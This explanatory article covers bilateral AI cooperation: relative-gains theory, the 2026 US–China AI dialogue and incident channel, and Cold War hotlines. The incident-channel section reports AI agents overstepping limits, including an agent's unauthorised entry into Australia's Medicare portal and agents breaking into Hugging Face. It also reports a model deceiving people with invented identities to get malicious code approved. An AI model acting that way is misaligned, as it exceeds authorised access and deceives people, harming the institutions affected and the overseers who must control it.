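# Bilateral AI cooperation: joint development and the management of risk

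## Two kinds of bilateral cooperation on AI

Bilateral cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of arrangements between two governments, either to develop the technology or to limit the harm it may do. Most of it is recent. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Researchers in the two countries began cooperating well before their governments did, and they work together more than scientists from any other two countries.

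The arrangements differ first in purpose. Joint development aims to produce or spread AI capability through shared research, computing, data, staff or investment, as when two governments pay for a data centre together. Risk cooperation aims to reduce harm from AI through warnings, testing, shared rules, limits or commitments to human control. In November 2024, for example, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, would control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

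Even rivals have reasons to develop technology together and to cooperate on managing risk. Some projects cost more than one state can afford, which is why several rival powers jointly fund the ITER fusion reactor. The motives for cooperating on risk are more varied. Criminal misuse crosses borders, so no state can deal with it alone. A leading state may give a rival a safety device because an accident in the rival's arsenal would hurt the leader too. Regularly observing each other's forces can make both sides less likely to misread each other.

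How closely two governments work together is separate from why they cooperate. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that pursue an agreed aim independently and in parallel, and "collaboration" for parties that pursue it jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards good uses, with no joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI institutes. (An AI institute is a government body that tests AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI.) Other authors use these terms differently. Governments can pursue either purpose in either way. For example, two states can fund parallel research programmes or put their scientists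 in one laboratory.

### What each form needs

| Form | Money and ownership | Access and secrecy | Verification | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants (development) | Public funds; terms for patents, data and publication | Entry to laboratories and datasets; protection for unpublished results | Audits of spending | Budget approval on each side; grant contracts |
| Shared computing (development) | Very large sums for chips, buildings and power; a contract on who owns the machines and the resulting models | Entry for both sides' users; protection for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | Identity checks on users; logs of what the machines run | Investment approval; export licences where chips cross a border |
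| Licensed chip exports (development) | Payment by the buyer; conditions on resale and use | Information for the seller's government on where the chips are; chip designs stay with the maker | Checks on location and end user | A licence under the exporting state's law |
| Dialogue (risk) | Staff and travel; nothing to own | Officials with rank and technical knowledge; each side chooses what to withhold | Little or none | Ordinary diplomatic authority |
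| Incident channel (risk) | A staffed line; nothing to own | A known contact on each side; warnings that do not expose weak points | A way to authenticate messages | Ordinary diplomatic authority; reporting duties for companies |
| Joint testing (risk) | Staff and computing; rules on who keeps tests and results | Access to models, most of them company property; secrecy for weapons-related questions | Repetition of the same tests by both sides | A mandate for each institute; company consent or a law that compels it |
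| Agreed limits (risk) | Inspection costs and forgone capability | Access to data centres or to records of computing use | The heaviest burden of any form | Domestic law that binds companies; a treaty if the limits are to last |

The main issues in joint development are money and property. Risk cooperation costs little by comparison, but it depends on access and on each side's ability to check the other, and these demands rise steeply from one form of cooperation to the next. A dialogue requires only officials and a place to meet. An incident channel, a fixed line through which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident, also requires a shared understanding of what counts as an incident and who should be told.

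Agreed limits need verification, which means using methods both sides accept to check that each is doing what it says. These checks can also reveal information they are not meant to collect. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors who enter a data centre to measure its computing power may also learn about its security systems. The Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, addressed this kind of problem by allowing the aircraft to carry only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

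Access matters for a different reason in joint development, where the partners offer capability. Export controls require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad, so a government can permit or refuse a chip sale. The United States designed its controls on advanced semiconductors to protect an American lead in AI by keeping those chips from China. Capability can also spread without hardware. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so generous access to a model can pass on part of its ability even if its weights stay secret.

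### From treaty to fact sheet

Governments record these arrangements in instruments of very different legal force. In the United States, treaties and executive agreements both bind the country under international law, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, while the president can conclude an executive agreement without that vote. The president's authority to do so comes from an earlier treaty, a statute, or the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. The reach of Article II is open to dispute, and courts have not defined it in much detail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

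When an arrangement needs public money, the legislature is involved again. To make an executive agreement compensating Canada for flood protection in the Columbia River Basin, the State Department relied on an existing treaty and a statute that appropriated the funds. A jointly funded AI research programme would presumably need something similar.

Non-binding instruments create no duty under international law, though they can carry political weight. The usual example is the memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent between governments, but the State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns negotiators that the United States has signed some memoranda that it considers binding. Whether a document is binding depends on what both sides intended, and its wording is evidence of that intent. *Guidance on Legal Determinations Under the Case-Zablocki Act*, written for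 staff of NOAA, the American oceans and weather agency, lists "shall", "Parties" and "entry into force" as binding language and "intend", "should" and "Participants" as non-binding. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, a 2025 arrangement with Britain, calls the two governments "Participants". The memorandum is not legally binding and commits neither government to a sum of money, as Chamber International's *UK & US Sign Technology Prosperity Deal* notes.

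Congress sees only some of these texts. A 2022 amendment to the Case-Zablocki Act requires the State Department to send Congress any non-binding instrument that could reasonably have a significant effect on foreign policy, or that the leaders of the relevant committees ask about in writing. The department must also state the legal authority for each one, and it cited Article II alone for every such instrument it published through July 2026. The law exempts instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, an exemption that could well cover a military hotline for AI incidents.

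A summit fact sheet is weaker still, because it is one government's account of what two leaders agreed, and the other government signs nothing. One example is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which followed President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House statements, which announced an AI incident channel among other things.

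Private companies build most advanced AI, and an agreement between governments ordinarily binds them only through domestic law, a licence or a contract. Joint development tends to produce chip licences and purchase contracts in the normal course of business, and these are enforceable whatever the legal status of the governments' memorandum. Risk cooperation has no equivalent commercial agreements. A government that has promised to warn another of AI incidents can keep the promise only if its own laboratories tell it what went wrong.

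### Relative gains

Two states may fail to agree on an arrangement that would benefit both because one fears that the other will gain more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern for relative gains, as opposed to absolute gains, which are what a state receives regardless of what others receive. The idea belongs to realism, the school that starts from the absence of any authority above states. Kenneth Waltz, one of its main theorists, wrote in 1979 that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" If the gains are divided two to one, he argued, the state that gains more may use the difference to damage or destroy the other.

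Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) made this the centre of a dispute with scholars such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, who held that institutions and repeated dealings allow self-interested states to cooperate. Grieco's states are "defensive positionalists". They do not necessarily want to pull ahead, but all of them fear that a partner will. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reproduces the formula Grieco proposed for the value U that a state puts on an arrangement:

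U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between them. Grieco argued that k is above zero even between allies.

Lieshout noticed that Grieco's formula is milder than the argument it was supposed to express. Grieco had written that a state will stay out of an arrangement if its partner gains more. Under that rule, a state that expects to gain 25 while its partner gains 60 would refuse. With k at 0.7, however, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state would join. Lieshout also objected that Grieco had ignored what happens to a state if it doesn't agree, since a state will accept a very lopsided alliance that saves it from certain destruction.

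Later work examined when k matters and where it comes from. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but much less once more than two compete. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier theorists had assumed different preferences. A political scientist concludes in a blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), that sensitivity to relative gains is an effect of the security environment and so needs to be explained. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not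 depend on them.

Both findings suggest that the United States and China would find it hard to cooperate on AI. The two countries lead the field, so their situation is close to Snidal's two-state case. If k depends on the security environment, it should be high wherever a gain in AI quickly increases military strength, and lower between allies.

### A worked example

Suppose that A leads in AI and B follows. Joint development would bring A a gain of 4 and B a gain of 6, since the follower has more to learn. Risk cooperation would bring each of them 3, and no agreement brings nothing. Each state values an arrangement at its own gain minus k times the other's gain. (This is a simplified variant of Grieco's formula, which uses the gap between the gains.)

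| k | A: joint development (4 − 6k) | A: risk cooperation (3 − 3k) | B: joint development (6 − 4k) | B: risk cooperation (3 − 3k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 4.67 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 3.33 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A prefers joint development when k is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, A prefers risk cooperation but would still accept joint development, because it is worth more than no agreement. Above 2/3, A accepts only risk cooperation, and at k = 1 that is worth no more to A than no agreement. B prefers joint development at every value of k. With Grieco's formula, the order of preferences is the same, but A's thresholds move to 1/2 and 2, and risk cooperation keeps its full value of 3 at any k because A and B receive equal payoffs from it.

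B can win A over by giving A one unit of B's own gain. Joint development then brings 5 to each, and both prefer it to risk cooperation at every k below 1. Such side-payments are common in practice; Grieco mentions the subsidies that drew Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System. They work when the gains are in money, but it is much less clear what B could offer A to make up for a military advantage.

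### Cheating, unequal exposure and mixed activities

The example assumes that both states keep their word. The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma, and *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives typical numbers for it. Two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 5. Over three rounds they lose 15 each, when they would have lost only 3 each by cooperating throughout. This difference is the usual reason for expecting states that deal with each other repeatedly to cooperate.

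That case fails if one player can eliminate the other in a single round. A dialogue carries little risk of this, but a limit on advanced AI carries a great deal if a secret breach could bring a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation with limited, agreed forms of verification is unlikely to raise the risk of military escalation. It is less clear whether limited checks would catch a breach in time.

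Equal gains from risk cooperation are also a simplifying assumption. Suppose A's economy is more exposed to AI accidents, so that A gains 4 from risk cooperation and B gains only 2. B then values it at 2 − 4k and refuses it once k exceeds 1/2. When k exceeds 2/3, A refuses joint development and B refuses risk cooperation, so they can agree on neither.

A danger grave enough to threaten both sides gives them a reason to cooperate, because failing to agree could leave both worse off. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), on the race to build AI far beyond human ability, argues that the United States and China would both prefer not to build it if there is a real chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. However, a country with that preference can still build the AI because it fears the other will. In the paper's example, the United States sees a 20 per cent chance that China will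 go ahead if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese lead no better than loss of control, so it builds the system itself.

Finally, some activities are both joint development and risk cooperation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes models safer but also more useful, and Bucknall and colleagues include such side effects among the four risks they see in shared safety research. Diplomatic forums can also combine the two kinds of cooperation. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the US–China dialogue on "super intelligence", the name the two presidents agreed to use for AI, covers benefits as well as risks. The size of the side effect can determine whether A gains from taking part. If k is 1/2 and a safety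 project worth 3 to each state also gives B some extra capability, A does better to stay out if that capability is worth more than 3 to B.

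## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, after more than two years of occasional contact, the United States and China both announced that they had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel, two of the least demanding forms of risk cooperation. By early December, there were no reports of a further dialogue session or a working channel. Much of the public record comes from only one government, usually the American one, and the two governments' accounts do not always match.

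### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American side raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its access to technology. Washington had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over those restrictions. The talks produced no joint statement, and the two governments did not hold a second round before President Joe Biden left office.

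At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima that November, Biden and Xi made their commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. But it covers only one decision, which neither military was likely to hand to a machine, and it came with no means of verification. A month later the two governments renewed their science agreement but kept AI out of it.

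### The talks resume

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the leaders discussed the idea without formalising it. Both accounts can be right if the presidents agreed in principle and left the date, agenda and delegations for later.

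On 4 September Reuters reported that the two countries were preparing mid-September talks on AI safety risks, the first formal talks on AI of Trump's second term. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, would lead the American side. 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026) summarised that report and added Beijing's response three days later, when Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

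Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles economic affairs, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and might meet again in about two months. The United States had also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how it would work. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the first dialogue had taken place. The spokesman did not mention a notification system, and China had not yet publicly responded to the proposal.

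The ministry spokesman also said that the AI talks had taken place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, in a round that also dealt with tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. This makes AI part of a series of meetings that both governments want to continue, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If it collapsed, the two governments might stop scheduling AI talks for reasons unrelated to AI.

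### Two texts from one state visit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published the commentary *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). It said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met. The White House released its fact sheet that evening. China published its own list of eight outcomes the next day, reproduced in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the AI passages, with the American wording as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

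| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
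| Incident channel | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Each passage has three sentences, in the same order and nearly the same words, so officials almost certainly worked from a common draft. The September outcome is firmer than a fact sheet from one side would be, because each government has told its own public that it agreed to the dialogue and the channel.

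Most of the differences are small. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted the New York meeting as the first. "By November" could mean before the month began, while "in November" allows any date up to the 30th.

The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump introduced the term because he dislikes "AI", and the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it, as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported. China's list mentions no such agreement, so only the American account supports the claim. The two texts probably have the same scope, since their sentences otherwise match. A dispute could still arise over whether a particular event belongs on the channel, because superintelligence in its older sense means AI far beyond human ability. A channel limited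 to incidents involving such AI would have carried no messages so far.

Neither text specifies who will attend the dialogue, what counts as an incident or when the channel will open, and neither limits what the two countries may develop.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Chinese officials spoke about the dialogue in general terms that autumn. On 28 September, Guo said that China was willing to keep communicating with the United States through it and that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, without naming it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

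The fullest description of the agenda came from Bessent, in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also expected the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In Washington, Xi had instead emphasized guarding together against misuse and malicious use. Bessent also said the two governments were still building the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement named the channel's staff or described what would happen after an alert.

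Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. The account contains nothing on military uses of AI.

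Bessent described a much more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If both governments hold to this, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

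Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account. Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with it, but he had used nearly the same words in Washington in September, when nobody reported a military agreement. Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also issued a joint statement in Shenzhen, which would have been a natural place to mention the subject. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published the commitment. Xi may have agreed orally and seen no reason to publicise it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one.

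Bessent's wording is also imprecise. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major operations. A human can also be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Since people already order major military operations, a promise that a human will be involved may require no change from either military. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

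It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Neither government seems to have announced one by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. A postponement seems somewhat more likely, because Beijing was evidently willing to publicise working-level meetings with the United States that month. Ng reported that China's commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier.

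### The record of crisis lines

Washington and Beijing have had direct lines for decades, but the lines have often failed when most needed. In 1998 the two countries agreed to set up a direct line between their presidents. Lim and Kok recall that when American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would speak to them.

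The two defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. In August 2022 China suspended several military contacts in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and China declined. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one.

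The equipment worked in 2023, and China chose not to answer. Refusing a call is a way for Beijing to show displeasure. Officials lower down may also be unwilling to speak before the leadership has settled its position. A new line for AI would not remove either obstacle, and an AI incident could easily resemble the Belgrade bombing, with an American system causing harm in China and American officials trying to explain that nobody had intended it. (Washington and Moscow built a more durable habit of contact, but their lines concerned nuclear forces.)

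The two militaries have separately been trying to improve crisis communication. Xinhua's list of the September outcomes includes an agreement to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had announced this work. The list does not connect the memorandum with the AI channel, so an incident with a military AI system might not be covered by either.

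### What a working channel has to settle

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that a channel needs designated points of contact, a way to classify incidents and procedures for emergency communication. A recent case outside the US–China relationship shows why each of these is harder than it sounds.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government learned of this only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Suppose the agent had broken into a Chinese health database instead, and the US–China channel had already existed.

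**Which incidents count**

In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. By that standard, American officials might have decided that a breach with minor effects did not qualify. Chinese investigators who found the intrusion themselves would have seen an American system inside a government database, which would look the same as espionage. The governments could avoid this problem by listing the types of event that require a warning, as well as the degrees of harm. For example, the list could include any unauthorised entry by an AI system into the other state's government networks.

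A broad list could also send so many cases through the channel that officials stop paying attention to it. Fortune reported that OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. In one of the best known, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. ChinaTechNews also mentions an Anthropic model that invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

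Misuse by outsiders is harder to classify. Bessent complains of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If criminals run a freely downloadable Chinese model on their own machines, its developer may never know, and the Chinese government would have nothing to report. Neither government would report an attack it had ordered. A government that warns of an incident is therefore also claiming that it did not intend it, and the other government has to decide whether to believe that.

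The US Treasury and China's senior economic officials have led the talks so far, but they do not usually investigate software. In the Medicare example, a message from one finance official to another would have had to pass through several offices before it reached anyone who could read the server logs. It would be better for each side to name a technical office, staff it at all hours, and let it reply without waiting for political instructions. The last of these would be the most difficult for Beijing, judging from the events of 1999 and 2023.

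Australia waited about three months, but a useful first notice would have to go out within a day or so, before the sender understands what happened, because agents can do a great deal in an hour. The notice could cover only which system is involved, whether it is still active and whether the sending government directed it. Technical details could follow. A short first notice is also less risky for the sender, because a full account of how an agent got in would reveal a weakness that the other government might exploit elsewhere.

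A warning that gets no answer leaves the sender guessing, as American officials were in 1999. At a minimum, the recipient should acknowledge the message and name a technical contact. It would also help if the recipient said whether it sees the same activity on its own networks and what it wants the sender to do, such as shut down the agent or preserve its logs. The recipient can do all of this without accepting the sender's explanation.

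**What companies must report first.** The Australian delay could have arisen at several points. OpenAI might have taken weeks to notice the breach, or more weeks to tell anyone outside the company. A direct line between governments shortens only the last step, when one government tells the other. The United States and Australia are close allies that share intelligence daily, so a lack of trust or of ways to communicate is unlikely to explain why Australia waited so long.

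Reporting laws only partly fill this gap. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in with minor effects might well fall outside it. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious cybersecurity incidents. That duty falls on the organisation whose network is affected, so it would not necessarily help when a Chinese company's agent breaks into a network abroad.

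For the channel to work in the Medicare example, American law would have to require OpenAI to report any entry into a foreign government's system within days of discovering it, whatever the damage. The September texts don't commit either government to such a law. Lim and Kok consider the private sector's absence a key weakness of the proposal. According to ABC News, OpenAI called in September for "secure channels of communication" through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats. But a voluntary arrangement would let the company decide whether to report.

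### The case for talking

Supporters of the talks base their case on dangers that both countries face. Sun argues that a notification system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", because they only need to recognise these shared dangers. Analysts who spoke to ABC News gave examples, including terrorist attacks that use AI and a loss of control over AI severe enough to threaten everyone, though they disagreed about how likely that loss of control was.

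Sun is right that two governments can open a line without trusting each other. They need a little more trust to use it, since a message that an intrusion was accidental is useful only if the other side might believe it. They could build that trust with small cases. If the United States reported a minor incident and Chinese investigators found the account accurate, the next warning would be more credible. This is a reason to set a fairly low reporting threshold at first, even if it means more messages.

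Each government may also learn about the other from the talks. Officials who explain how their country tests models before release reveal what it worries about and how far its companies cooperate with the state. Bessent's hope of preventing misunderstanding depends on such knowledge. It is useful even to officials who expect the rivalry to continue, because it makes them less likely to mistake a safety measure for a military one, or a company's error for a government decision.

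Others see value in the dialogue itself. George Chen, a partner at the American consultancy The Asia Group, considered the New York meeting a success because both sides committed to another meeting. He told Lim and Kok that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built", and that later sessions could take up harder subjects such as AI weapons and distillation. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, regards the notification system as a confidence-building measure that both countries could easily adopt, but doubts that they will use it effectively.

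The channel also suits two governments that worry about relative gains, because each receives warnings from the other and neither has to hand over chips, data or models. But the incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 involved American models, so American officials might have to send most of the early warnings. China would then learn about American failures without disclosing as many of its own.

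### Distillation and chips

Twelve days before the New York talks, three American government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies said the firms had probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge, and Beijing called the accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok.

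Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique when the subject came up in talks in July. One American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. This disagreement directly affects the dialogue, because if distillation explains most of China's progress, the United States has a strong reason to restrict Chinese access to its models, and joint work on testing becomes harder to justify at home. Such restrictions would not be worth the damage to the talks if distillation explains only a small part.

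The chip dispute intensified again three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, AsiaOne reported. The new measures covered chips in data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The best chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. Bessent said Chinese firms were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, and guessed that the firms were many years behind.

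On the same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. According to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles around it. Mao did not threaten to cancel the summit.

Bessent maintained that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". The Chinese government has tended to connect the two, as it did in Geneva. It is hard for American negotiators to trade one for the other because the Treasury leads the dialogue while the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and Bessent could not relax those rules on his own. He had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the rules before playing down their differences.

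The controls have not stopped the leaders from discussing AI. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety three days after the new restrictions. The controls' effect on working-level talks is harder to judge. If the November exchange was delayed, the restrictions are one possible cause, but no official on either side has said so.

### Suspicion on both sides

Neither president has shown much interest in restraint for its own sake. When Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system at the White House in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Earlier that month he had told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a way to compete, which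 "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Beijing suspects that talk of safety is a way to hold China back. It has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, and Chen told Lim and Kok that China regards an American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and cooperation between the two countries, but also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. A Chinese reader could reasonably take the essay as a plea for safety or as a plan to keep the United States ahead.

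The Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" that would give the United States an advantage. ChinaTechNews reported that Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Each government initially thought that the case for slowing down served the other. The language softened before the state visit, and an incident channel avoids this objection because it doesn't slow either country down. Harjani expects companies in both countries to keep pressing for an advantage regardless of the talks. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

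## American–Soviet cooperation on nuclear risk

The crisis lines that the United States and the Soviet Union set up from 1963 onwards were more successful than those between Washington and Beijing. The two rivals never built a weapon together, and for much of the period they were enlarging the arsenals they aimed at each other. But they agreed on what to warn each other about, and in 1988 each side measured a nuclear explosion on the other's territory. American laboratories later tried similar cooperation with Chinese laboratories, but that programme collapsed in 1999.

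### Hotlines and notifications

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), signed the following June, set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link for use "in time of emergency". Each government looked after the equipment on its own territory and promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but neither promised to report anything. According to *Hotline*, an official account republished by the Federation of American Scientists, American negotiators wanted to keep the line for crises that moved too fast for ordinary consultation. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Washington used it to explain movements of its Mediterranean fleet that Moscow might have misread.

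Later agreements added duties to report.

| Agreement | What each side must report | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing; the leaders decide when to use it | Direct link between heads of government |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediately: unexplained incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and unidentified objects on missile-warning systems or interference with them, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. In advance: missile launches that leave its territory in the other's direction | Hotline for urgent clarification |
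| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Dangerous operations at sea, normally three to five days ahead; information about incidents afterwards | Radio broadcasts for advance notices; naval attachés for incidents |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Missile launches that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already covered; later, notices under other treaties | Satellite link between the two Centers |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Every launch of a strategic ballistic missile, at least 24 hours ahead, with the date, launch area and impact area | The Centers |

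The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) relied heavily on each government's own judgement. Each promised whatever safeguards against accidental use it considered necessary, and had to warn the other only of events that it judged could lead to nuclear war. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. The agreement arguably required the Soviet Union to notify the United States, but the incident became public only in the 1990s.

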